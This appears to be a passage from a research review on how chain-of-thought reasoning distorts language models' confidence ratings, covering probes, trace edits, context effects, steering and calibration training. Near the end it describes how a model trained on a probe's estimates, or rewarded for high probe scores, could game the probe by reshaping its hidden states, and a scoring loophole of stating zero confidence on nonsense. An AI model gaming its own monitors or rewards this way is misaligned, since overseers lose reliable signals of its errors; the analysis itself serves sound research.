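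A low cosine between the probe directions from two conditions is weak evidence of distortion. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports nearly perpendicular probe directions for different datasets. Differences in prompt format are another risk. According to *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026), if each type of reasoning comes from its own benchmark, a probe can succeed by recognising the benchmark.

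A test should also report calibration separately from discrimination, and report the share of ratings at the maximum, because a ranking can depend on very few answers. In Cacioli's study, numerical ratings had an AUROC between 0.53 and 0.68, but this ranking came from the 3–13% of ratings below the maximum.

### Editing the trace

If an edit to the trace changes the model's confidence in the same answer, the text has a causal effect. Welch and colleagues' masking experiment is an example. But any edit can have side effects. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports that when a neutral sentence that named no action was inserted into an agent's reasoning, the agent's preferred action changed in 9.6% of cases. An experiment therefore needs a neutral edit of similar length as a control.

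Rewriting a whole trace is riskier because paraphrasing alone can remove expressions of doubt. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) found that the probability of a sentence expressing doubt fell from 0.153 in unedited reasoning to 0.068 after paraphrasing. The models then continued in the same assertive style, with a probability of 0.076. When Yoon and colleagues had GPT-4.1 remove expressions of doubt from traces, some of the effect could therefore have come from the rewriting itself. A second rewrite with instructions to keep every doubt would show how much. Models are less likely to react to the tampering itself, since *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (Napa, Singh and colleagues, 2026) found that they detect such changes only modestly well.

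The cleanest edits to reasoning text change only a number. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026) tested four open-weight models that wrote confidence ratings during their reasoning. The researchers chose questions that a model solved in some traces and failed in others, cut failed traces after the mistaken step, and set the ratings there to 95%, 50% or 10%. They then sampled eight continuations of each version, 21,200 in all. They report that the models respond to the inserted ratings, although the models' own ratings rarely reflect errors. This experiment measures how stated confidence affects later reasoning. The same design could test the reverse effect, which is the one at issue here, by editing one sentence of reasoning and measuring the change in a later rating.

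### Giving one trace to another run or model

If a fresh run of the same model receives exactly the same text, it computes the same hidden states, apart from rounding, so it is not an independent check. The test becomes informative when the researcher changes the text around the trace, for instance by moving the trace to the user's message or using a different prompt.

Giving the reasoning text to a different model can show how much of the confidence signal is in the text alone. *Read Your Own Mind* gave GPT-4o-mini only DeepSeek's reasoning, had it predict DeepSeek's answer, and used the entropy of these predictions as a measure of uncertainty. With traces of about 3,400 tokens, this measure detected wrong answers almost as well as DeepSeek's own confidence ratings (AUROC 0.841 against 0.851).

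The researchers conclude that DeepSeek has no directly accessible sense of its uncertainty and has to write out alternatives first. Their result shows that the text is enough to produce an equally good signal, but the two signals had a rank correlation of only 0.57, so they often differed on which answers were doubtful. The researchers did not examine hidden states, where Zhang and colleagues found information about correctness in the same model.

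Another option is to swap traces between runs. Kumaran and colleagues controlled their newline swaps with swaps between cases of similar confidence, which show how much swapping itself disrupts the rating. With traces, one could replace the original first with a confident trace and then with a hesitant one, both for the same question and ending in the same answer.

### Cutting the trace at several points

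Asking for a rating at several points in a trace shows where confidence changes. Yoon and colleagues let the model answer again at each point, so the answer could change along with the rating. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026), which covers vision-language models, keeps the original final answer. It cuts the trace just before a phrase such as "Wait" or "Let me recheck", and again at the first sentence boundary after it, so any change in the rating comes from the short piece of text between the two cuts.

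A rise in confidence along the trace isn't necessarily a distortion, because later steps can legitimately support the answer. The same applies to Finlay and colleagues' ratings before and after an answer. Comparing right and wrong answers to the same question is more informative. If confidence rises equally for both, the text is making the model more confident without helping it tell them apart.

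### Moving a probe from direct answers to reasoned ones

A researcher can also train a probe on hidden states from answers without reasoning and apply it unchanged to hidden states from answers with reasoning. If the probe still ranks right answers above wrong ones, the signal has kept its direction. If it no longer does, the signal may have disappeared, or the model may now represent it along another direction.

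Let $w$ be the probe's weights and $\mu$ the average hidden state for right answers minus the average for wrong ones. The probe's scores for the two groups differ on average by

$$\text{gap} = w^\top \mu$$

Suppose reasoning adds the same vector $c$ to every hidden state. Every score then shifts by $w^\top c$, which can ruin calibration but doesn't change the gap or the ranking. If reasoning instead rotates $\mu$ until it is perpendicular to $w$, the gap is zero even though the two groups' averages still differ. If $\mu$ shrinks to zero, the averages no longer differ in any direction. Training a new probe on the states with reasoning distinguishes the last two cases.

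| Old probe, tested with reasoning | New probe, trained with reasoning | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks well, calibrated | Ranks well | Signal unchanged |
| Ranks well, badly calibrated | Ranks well | Signal shifted in level |
| Near chance | Ranks well | Signal moved to another direction |
| Near chance | Near chance | No linear signal at this layer and token |

Even the last row does not prove that the information is gone, since Boppana and colleagues' single-token probes failed where probes that combined many tokens succeeded. Researchers should try other tokens, layers and types of probe before concluding that the information is lost.

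A successful new probe needs checking too. It should be trained on the same number of examples as the old one and tested on questions outside its training data. It might also have learned something that exists only with reasoning, such as how a failed trace tends to end. In that case, reasoning has replaced the old signal with a new one. If reasoning merely moved the signal, the new probe's scores should largely agree with the old probe's scores for the same answers without reasoning.

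Some probes transfer between prompts. In *HACK* (2025), probes for hallucinations in Llama-3.1-8B lost less than 5% under other prompt settings on TriviaQA. *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (2026) reports that probes for the current step of a solution, trained on solutions in a fixed format, also work on free-form ones. Neither study tests the transfer that matters here, which is whether a correctness probe trained on direct answers also works on reasoned ones.

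Even successful transfer would not show that the model uses the signal. In the small model that Nwadike and colleagues studied, probes predicted the final outcome with an AUROC of about 0.94 by the end of the trace, but steering the model along the correctness directions did not consistently improve its reasoning.

### The same trace in different contexts

*Reasoning Shift* (Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev, 2026) held the reasoning text constant and varied what came before it. The study first found that five reasoning models wrote up to 74% fewer reasoning tokens on a problem when the prompt also contained unrelated material. It then tested whether such material affects the confidence of Qwen3-32B on the 500 competition problems in MATH-500.

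The model wrote traces in three contexts: the problem alone, the problem after a long passage from Shakespeare's plays, and the problem as the second in a conversation. The researchers replaced the last 64 tokens of each trace with a passage in which the model begins to rate its partial solution on the ten-category scale that Kumaran and colleagues used. They did this for every trace in four contexts, including one with 128 tokens of Shakespeare and one with 16,000. The table shows how often the model chose the highest rating.

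| Where the model wrote the trace | Rated with the problem alone | Rated after 128 tokens | Rated after 16,000 tokens | Rated in a conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem alone | 62.0% | 68.0% | 90.4% | 78.4% |
| After Shakespeare | 41.2% | 48.2% | 85.4% | 64.4% |
| In a conversation | 46.8% | 55.5% | 86.7% | 70.5% |

In this experiment, irrelevant context affected the ratings more than the differences between traces did. The share of top ratings varies by 28 to 44 points across each row, where the trace is the same and the context changes, but by only 5 to 21 points within a column, where the context is the same and the traces differ.

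The pattern also appeared when the researchers kept only the first half of each trace. For traces written with the problem alone, the share of top ratings rose from 38.0% without added text to 57.8% after 16,000 tokens of it. On a 0 to 99 scale, the increase was smaller, from 85.9% to 90.4%, but statistically significant. The model was also more likely to finish its reasoning within the next 64 tokens, doing so in 46% of cases after 16,000 tokens of Shakespeare, compared with 21% when the problem stood alone.

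Rodionov and colleagues counted only top ratings because the model nearly always chose one of the two highest categories. They did not compare the ratings with correctness, so the results show that the level of the ratings shifted, but not whether calibration or ranking became worse. A passage of Shakespeare is also very different from an instruction to do a second task. Still, anyone who compares ratings under two prompts now has to show that the extra words alone don't explain the difference.

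### A two-by-two design

Miao and Ungar compared prompts before the model had written any reasoning, while most other experiments vary the reasoning, with little attention to what the prompt says is coming. Varying both independently would separate their effects. The design below is a proposal with invented numbers.

The researcher first samples several reasoning traces per question with a prompt that asks only for a solution, and keeps the questions that produced both right and wrong answers. The researcher then gives the model each answer in four versions. The prompt either asks only for a solution or also says that the model must rate its confidence, and the answer appears either after its trace or without it. All four versions have the same request for a rating after the answer. The researcher reads the hidden states at the same token in each version, such as the newline after the answer.

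The table gives invented AUROC values for the ratings, computed within questions.

| Cause of the distortion | No text, not announced | No text, announced | Text, not announced | Text, announced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning text | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Expected task | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Both, separately | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Only the combination | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

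All four rows begin and end with the same values, so an experiment that ran only the two extreme versions could not distinguish them. The interaction measures whether the text does more harm when the prompt has announced the rating:

$$I = (Y_{\text{text, ann.}} - Y_{\text{no text, ann.}}) - (Y_{\text{text, not ann.}} - Y_{\text{no text, not ann.}})$$

Here $Y$ is the AUROC in each version. $I$ is zero in the first three rows and −0.15 in the last. If reasoning helps, as Yoon and colleagues' results suggest it might, the versions with text would have higher AUROCs than those without. The researcher should repeat the analysis for ECE and for the cosine between the accuracy and confidence directions.

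If Miao and Ungar's effect is real and comes from expecting both tasks, the cosine should fall even in the version with an announcement and no reasoning text. They added solving to a rating task, whereas this design adds rating to a solving task, so a prompt that asks only for a rating would be a useful extra condition.

The versions without a trace need filler text of the same length, since even 128 irrelevant tokens raised the share of top ratings in *Reasoning Shift*. The prompt without the announcement needs a neutral sentence in its place. A model that expects to rate itself might also reason differently, and reusing the same traces leaves out this possible effect. Measuring it would require a separate comparison of traces written under each prompt.

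The test also needs a large sample. With 100 right and 100 wrong answers, an AUROC of 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.034. For four independent groups of that size, the standard error of the interaction is roughly 0.07, so even the invented value of −0.15 is only about two standard errors from zero. Using the same answers in all four versions should reduce the error, but detecting smaller interactions would still take several hundred right and several hundred wrong answers.

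No published study appears to have run all four versions, but several have run parts.

| Study | Reasoning text | What the prompt announces |
|---|---|---|
| *Read Your Own Mind* | None to several thousand tokens | Solving and rating |
| Hiremath and Hiremath | None to a full exploration | Solving; the rating request comes later |
| *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification* (2025) | Present | Solving; the rating request comes later |
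| Miao and Ungar | Absent | Rating, with or without solving |

Combining these results can't fill in the design, because the models and questions differ and the studies that vary the text also let the answers change. For the two versions with text, *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (Im, Oldfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a suitable method, which keeps a response fixed, changes only the prompt, and compares the model's next-token probabilities at each position. The paper uses this method to study how a suggestion in the prompt influences reasoning that never mentions the suggestion. The prompt could contain an announced rating instead.

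*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* comes close to comparing models with and without reasoning when they don't know that a decision will follow. Eight models answered questions, four of them with reasoning, and rated their confidence in a separate step. They later decided whether to give the answer to a user or abstain. The ratings predicted this decision better than they predicted correctness, with a median AUROC difference of 0.16 for models that reasoned and 0.13 for those that did not. The two groups did not differ significantly, so there is no sign that reasoning widened the gap. But only Qwen3 235B appeared in both groups, so this is mostly a comparison between different models.

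## Ways to reduce the distortion

The remedy depends on the kind of distortion. If reasoning only shifts a confidence signal up or down, a correction fitted on past answers is enough. If the signal has lost information about whether the answer is correct, or the model's confidence rating omits information in its hidden states, the estimate has to come from another signal or the model has to learn to rate its confidence differently.

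### Rating confidence in a separate pass

The simplest change is to ask for the solution and the rating in separate runs. Miao and Ungar propose this as a response to the reasoning contamination effect, using their solve-only and rate-only prompts, so that no reasoning text comes before the rating and distorts it. A fresh prompt also leaves out unrelated text from earlier in a conversation. Rodionov and colleagues found that such text raises ratings.

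The extra run takes little compute because a rating is only a few tokens long. The main drawback is that a rating given without the answer can't separate successful runs from failed ones. In Kale's measurements on mathematics, the ratings of GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an average AUROC of 0.61 before solving and 0.77 after.

A compromise is to show the model its finished answer in a fresh prompt, without the trace, and ask it to rate its confidence. The rating can depend on the answer but not on how confident the reasoning sounds. However, the model also can't use the alternatives in the trace, and Yoon and colleagues found that considering alternatives improves calibration. Miao and Ungar don't report how well calibrated the ratings from their joint prompt were, so we don't know how much separating the rating from the answering improves calibration by itself.

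### Steering the rating towards a probe's estimate

Miao and Ungar build a two-stage method on the separate pass to address the gap between the stated confidence and the hidden states. In the first stage, their accuracy probe estimates the model's chance of solving the problem from the hidden state at the end of the prompt. They then adjust this estimate with isotonic regression, which fits a non-decreasing curve to a separate set of labelled questions. The adjusted estimate is the target $c_q$ for question $q$.

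The second stage finds the steering strength that should produce this target. On validation questions, the researchers varied the strength $\alpha$ from −2 to 2 in steps of 0.1 and recorded the average stated confidence $g(\alpha)$ at each step. They then read the resulting curve backwards:

$$\alpha_q = g^{-1}(c_q)$$

If the probe gives a problem a 30% chance and the validation ratings averaged 30% at a steering strength of −0.6, the researchers steer the model at −0.6 on that problem. They average 50 steered ratings per problem to get the final estimate.

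The table shows ECE on MATH in percentage points. SteerConf is an earlier method that combines ratings given under prompts ranging from cautious to confident.

| Model | Unsteered ratings | SteerConf | Two-stage steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14.9 | 46.3 | 3.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 35.1 | 24.3 | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.0 | 19.5 | 10.7 |

The paper describes the improvement in the three models as a four- to sevenfold reduction, but by these figures the factor ranges from 3.4 for Qwen to 10.6 for Mistral.

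The table doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from steering, because it has no row for the probe's estimate alone. Steering may make the estimate slightly worse, because the curve $g$ is an average over questions, and the model rates some questions higher than others at the same strength. If its ratings for a question lie 10 points above the curve, the steered rating will be about 10 points above the target. Unless these deviations contain information that the probe missed, reporting $c_q$ directly would be more accurate and would require neither steering nor sampled ratings. Steering has a clearer use when the model has to write the number as part of a longer response, but the experiment didn't test that.

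The evaluation is also easier than one that scores individual answers. Miao and Ungar compare the average rating for each question with the share of correct answers among 50 solutions. If a model solves a problem half the time, a rating of 0.5 counts as perfect. Scoring each answer separately would give the same rating a Brier score of 0.25, because it doesn't distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. The method's Brier scores of 0.021 to 0.035 are therefore not comparable with those of most other studies.

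The method can also fail if steering doesn't move the ratings far enough. As the steering strength increased from −0.75 to 0.75, Qwen's average rating rose from 29% to 93% on MATH, but only from 53% to 64% on TruthfulQA. Steering might not reach a target of 20% on TruthfulQA even at greater strengths. The calibration results cover only MATH, where Qwen's ratings responded most. The model gives its rating without access to its solution, so the method avoids the effects of a reasoning trace and can't be used to learn how to correct them.

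### Reporting the probe's estimate directly

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) tested direct readouts on models that had already reasoned. The main model was Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a version of Qwen3-8B that the company Eternis trained to forecast events. The questions concern real events, such as where a court hearing will take place, and most come with news articles. The model reasons, then gives an answer and a probability that the answer is right.

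The probe used the hidden states of all the tokens up to the end of the reasoning, rather than just one token's. The researchers tried three ways of combining them. Mean pooling averages the hidden states, attention pooling learns which tokens to weight most, and covariance pooling measures which features of the hidden states vary together. Attention probes ranked answers well but were persistently overconfident, so the researchers chose a covariance probe at layer 21 of 36. They repeated the experiment on two general models from Zhipu AI, using a mean-pooling probe for GLM-4.7-Flash and an attention probe for GLM-4.5-Air.

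| Model | ECE, stated | ECE, probe | AUROC, stated | AUROC, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 0.093 | 0.044 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.287 | 0.054 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.255 | 0.102 | 0.69 | 0.78 |

For the Eternis model, the probe corrected the level of confidence but was no better at ranking answers. Forecasts with a stated probability of 0.93 came true 70% of the time, and those at 0.75 only 44% of the time. Mapping 0.93 to 0.70 and 0.75 to 0.44 would remove much of this error without access to hidden states. Sarfati and colleagues don't report such a correction for the forecasts, although they could have fitted one on the thousands of labelled forecasts they used to train the probe. They also seem to have picked the layer and probe type based on results on the test questions, which would make the probe look somewhat better than it is.

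*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) compares expected calibration error (ECE) before and after Platt scaling, a correction that fits an S-shaped curve to past results. Before scaling, a linear probe had an ECE of 0.141 and a small neural network probe 0.125, about the same as the 0.130 for answer frequency. Scaling lowered the probes' ECE to 0.072 and 0.039, respectively. It also improved the output-based signals, most of which ended up with a lower ECE than the probes.

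The GLM probes also ranked answers better than the stated rating did, which no rescaling of that rating could achieve. Part of this gain is uncertain because many traces already contained a draft answer or a stated probability before the point where the researchers cut them off. When they kept only traces without such leaks, the probe's AUROC advantage was 0.110 for GLM-4.5-Air, clearly above zero, and 0.055 for GLM-4.7-Flash, with a confidence interval that included zero.

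The best evidence for reading confidence directly from hidden states comes from mathematics. Sarfati and colleagues trained a probe on the hidden state just before the final answer in Qwen3-8B's solutions to MATH problems, then tested it on 580 solutions to AIME and AMC competition problems. The probe's AUROC was 0.894, compared with 0.752 for the best signal from token probabilities. Its ECE was 0.083, compared with 0.270 for token probabilities even after isotonic regression. However, the test pools AIME problems with much easier AMC problems, so the probe may have detected difficulty rather than mistakes.

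Once trained, a probe adds almost no computation, since the model produces the hidden states anyway. But it requires access to the model's weights and labelled answers from a similar domain. On forecasting questions from Al Jazeera, which differed from the training data, the Eternis probe's ECE rose to 0.140, still lower than the stated probability's 0.178.

A probe can also help before the model has solved anything. Kale's *Future Confidence Distillation* starts with a probe $T$ that reads the hidden state after the answer. It then trains a second predictor $D$, which sees only the hidden state before the answer, to match the first one's output:

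$$\min_D \sum_i \bigl(D(h_{\text{before},i}) - T(h_{\text{after},i})\bigr)^2$$

Kale reports that this recovers much of the calibration gained by waiting for the answer, and that the predictor also works on other datasets in the same domain. The estimate is useful for deciding whether a question is worth a long trace. It doesn't replace a rating of the finished answer, because the predictor that minimises this squared error gives questions that look alike beforehand the average of their later estimates.

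### Agreement and masking

Agreement and masking address the loss of information in answer-token probabilities. Agreement between sampled traces usually remained informative in Welch and colleagues' experiments, but measuring it takes a lot of computation for reasoning models. The reasoning version of Qwen3-VL-8B wrote an average of 1,373 tokens per trace on MathVista and 295 on OK-VQA, so ten samples take about 13,700 tokens per MathVista question and 2,950 per OK-VQA question. Generating the samples in parallel limits the delay but not the total computation.

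Using fewer samples saves money but gives a coarser signal. With five samples, the share that agree with the most common answer can take at most five values, so many questions tie. Welch and colleagues report that the ranking worsens only gradually as the number of samples falls. They suggest using the probability of "yes" when repeated sampling is too expensive, though it is less reliable and took one further piece of reasoning in their experiments. More samples don't help when every trace reaches the same wrong answer, a problem that Tan and colleagues documented.

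Masking mentions of the answer in the trace takes much less compute, because the model recomputes the answer's probability in a single pass without generating new text. On OK-VQA, masking ranked answers about as well as agreement among ten traces, although the masking result covers only questions whose trace mentioned the answer. On MathVista, it did far worse than agreement. Masking helped entropy more than probability on MathVista. Reasoning had lowered entropy's PRR from 0.526 to 0.075, and masking raised it to 0.264.

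To mask the answer in the reasoning, a program has to find it by matching text. This works for an answer such as "firetruck" but not for 2, since the same digit may appear throughout the calculation. Masking is therefore best suited to short factual answers, for which reasoning often brings little improvement. The method also requires token probabilities.

### Stopping the reasoning early

If longer reasoning raises confidence without improving the answer, one could stop it before that happens. Under CABStop, the rule that Hiremath and Hiremath propose for this, a program does the following after every block of reasoning tokens:

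1. It extracts the model's current answer and stated confidence $\hat{p}_t$.
2. It estimates the chance $\hat{\alpha}_t$ that the answer is right, for instance by sampling five continuations of the reasoning and counting how many agree with it.
3. It stops and returns the current answer and rating if $\hat{p}_t - \hat{\alpha}_t > \delta$. Otherwise, the model continues until it reaches a maximum length.

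The paper recommends $\delta = 0.10$ as a starting point but does not test the rule, and the rule's design has several problems.

The rule cuts an answer short when the model's confidence, $\hat{p}_t$, is at least 10 points above the estimated accuracy, $\hat{\alpha}_t$, and then returns that excessive confidence with the answer. If $\hat{\alpha}_t$ is good enough to decide when to stop, the program could report it instead of $\hat{p}_t$.

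A threshold of 0.10 also seems too low for the model studied, Llama-3.1-8B. Its average confidence exceeded its accuracy by at least 24 points at every level of reasoning. If agreement tracked accuracy, the rule would usually stop at the first check, even when the question needed more reasoning.

Hiremath and Hiremath argue that the rule is optimal if confidence never falls and estimated accuracy stays roughly constant. Under those assumptions, however, the gap between them can only grow, so any lower threshold would stop at least as early, with a gap at least as small. The argument therefore supports stopping as soon as possible rather than at a threshold of 0.10.

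The sampling also takes a lot of compute. Suppose a trace has 2,048 tokens, the program checks every 256, and each continuation runs to the end. Five continuations per check add up to about 36,000 tokens, more than 17 times the length of the trace. The program could instead have the model answer immediately at each check, but all five answers would then follow from the same text. If that text already implied a conclusion, the answers would agree even if the conclusion was wrong. Hiremath and Hiremath acknowledge a related failure, in which the model is consistently wrong and the rule doesn't stop.

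Sarfati and colleagues tested a simpler way to decide, before any reasoning, whether the model should reason at all. They gave the larger Eternis-Forecaster 32B an empty reasoning section, so it had to answer at once, and computed the entropy over its eight most probable answers. In the third of questions with the lowest entropy, reasoning raised accuracy only from 54% to 56%. In the third with the highest entropy, accuracy rose from 9% to 13%, and the articles seldom contained the right answer. A classifier based on the distribution over those eight answers let the model skip reasoning when it was unlikely to change the outcome. This cut token use by 30% to 47% and changed accuracy by no more than about one percentage point.

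In the same experiment, the model's stated probability was nearly the same with and without reasoning, with a rank correlation of 0.90 across questions and no systematic shift. The answer probabilities changed more, and reasoning concentrated them further on the leading answer for about two thirds of questions. When the model's immediate answer was wrong, reasoning corrected it in only 4% of cases and settled on the same wrong answer in 72%. For this model, the entropy before reasoning is a warning sign that takes little compute to measure and that the trace cannot affect, while the stated probability needed no such safeguard. Forecasting may be unusual in this respect, because more reasoning can't supply missing news.

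### Training a model to give honest ratings

Training can be used to improve the confidence rating itself, whereas steering and probes work around a poor one. Developers often train reasoning models by rewarding correct final answers. This reward doesn't depend on the stated confidence, so a wrong answer gets the same reward whether it was confident or cautious, and calibration can get worse as accuracy improves. The usual solution is to add a reward that scores the rating with a proper scoring rule, which gives the best expected score to an honest probability.

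The Brier score is such a rule. Suppose an answer has a probability $q$ of being right and the model states $p$. The squared error is $(1-p)^2$ if the answer is right and $p^2$ if it is wrong, so its expected value is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The second term on the right doesn't depend on the rating, and the first is zero only when $p = q$. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, stating 0.7 gives an expected error of 0.21, while stating 1 gives 0.30.

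Not every reasonable-looking penalty has this property. If the penalty were the plain distance between the rating and the outcome, its expected value would be

$$q(1-p) + (1-q)p = q + (1-2q)p$$

For any $q$ above 0.5, the expected penalty falls as $p$ rises. At $q = 0.7$, it would be 0.30 for stating 1 and 0.42 for honestly stating 0.7, so training with this penalty would teach a model to exaggerate its confidence.

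The Brier score is also not enough by itself when the model chooses its own answer. An honest rating has an expected error of $q(1-q)$, which is zero for an answer that is certainly wrong. A model could get a perfect score by writing nonsense and stating 0% confidence. Adding a point for a correct answer removes this loophole. With $c = 1$ for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = c - (p - c)^2$$

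and its expected value is $q^2 - (p-q)^2$. An honest rating now earns $q^2$, so the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and then rating it honestly.

According to Sarfati and colleagues, *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani and colleagues, 2026) uses this combination of correctness and Brier rewards to train models to give an answer with a stated confidence. Sarfati and colleagues also describe a refinement, DCPO, from *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma and colleagues, 2026). DCPO optimises the reasoning tokens and the confidence tokens separately, out of concern that improving accuracy and improving calibration can require conflicting changes to the model's weights. Like the separate pass, DCPO keeps the two tasks from interfering, but it does so during training, and the model can still read its own reasoning when it gives the rating.

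Sarfati and colleagues reproduced DCPO on Qwen3-8B and tested it on the AIME and AMC problems. After isotonic regression, the trained model's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.125, slightly better than the 0.143 of a new probe. Without the regression, the stated confidence was less well calibrated, so training had not fully corrected the level of confidence on unfamiliar problems. The probe still ranked answers better than any output-based signal, with an AUROC of 0.929 versus 0.865, so the hidden states held some information about correctness that did not reach the outputs.

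A proper scoring rule also can't give a model information it lacks. If a model can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones, the best it can learn is to state its average accuracy every time. Explaining the rule to the model isn't enough either. The prompt for the Eternis forecasters describes the Brier reward in detail, but the 8B model was still overconfident.

Several other methods train models to state their confidence more accurately. Miao and Ungar describe *ConfTuner* (Li and colleagues, 2025) as fine-tuning with proper scoring rules and *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni and colleagues, 2026) as reinforcement learning with a reward for calibrated confidence. Their comparison includes neither method, so it doesn't show whether steering works better than training. *ADVICE*, by Seo and colleagues, fine-tunes models to fix a more specific fault, confidence ratings that don't depend on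 the answer. Training with a scoring rule may not fix this fault if the data contain only one answer per question, because a model can then earn most of the reward by judging how hard the question is.

*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) examines how training a model to rate its confidence at the end of a reasoning trace changes the model internally. After training, the model was more often uncertain when it was wrong. The main internal change was in the late layers, where the states behind high and low ratings became more clearly separated. The paper takes this as evidence that the model already had a weak confidence signal and that training improved how it turned the signal into a rating. If so, training would directly address ratings that no longer match the hidden states, though the clearer separation does not prove that the original signal was about correctness.

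A model can also be trained to state the level of agreement among sampled answers, so that users would need only one response. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* tried this with Gemma 3 4B, using answers sampled in advance and low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains small additional matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. The first, preregistered version failed. It had kept only questions whose most common answer was correct, and the target ratings for these hardly varied. The study then added the 893 questions, out of 2,000, whose most common answer was wrong, and describes the outcome as a rescue. Because this change came after the first result, it needs confirmation on new data. The training responses contained only an answer and a rating, so it is also unclear whether the method works after a chain of thought.

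Developers update their models often, and retraining a remedy after each update is expensive. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) trains a LoRA adapter to rate answers and then applies it to other checkpoints of the model. In early experiments, this transfer depended on rating answers with the model's existing output layer instead of training a separate one.

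### Training on a probe's output

Probes are often better calibrated than stated ratings, so a next step is to train a model to state what its probe predicts. Sarfati and colleagues suggest this but did not try it, and they note that the training might sharpen the internal signal or degrade it.

The risk depends on how the training works. Suppose training minimises $(p - s)^2$, where $p$ is the stated confidence and $s$ is the probe's estimate. If training can change the hidden states that the probe reads, the model can reduce this loss either by learning to state the probe's estimate or by shifting its hidden states until the probe agrees with its old ratings. A model that rates everything 95% would reach zero loss if its hidden states changed so that the probe also returned 95% every time. Neither number would then indicate which answers were wrong. Rewarding a model for high probe scores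 would be riskier still, because the model could earn reward by producing hidden states that look like those of correct answers.

Fixed targets remove this incentive. A researcher can run the probe on the original model, save its estimates and train the model to give ratings that match them. The hidden states may still drift during training, so the old probe may no longer fit the new model. With LoRA, the researcher can switch the adapter off when the probe reads the hidden states and on again for the rating, so the probe's input for a given text is the same as before training. Kale's method avoids this drift because it trains a separate predictor and never changes the model.

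The DCPO experiment is some evidence that training for calibration need not destroy the signal. A new probe on the trained model had an AUROC of 0.929, compared with 0.894 for the probe on the original model. But DCPO based its rewards on whether the model's answers were right, not on a probe's output. The two models were also given different prompts, and the probe's training data overlapped with DCPO's.

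Researchers can check whether training a model on a probe has damaged the probe by comparing it with a newly trained one, as they do when moving a probe from direct answers to reasoned ones. This requires correctness labels from after the model's training. If both probes fail, the model's training has probably removed the information it was supposed to bring out.
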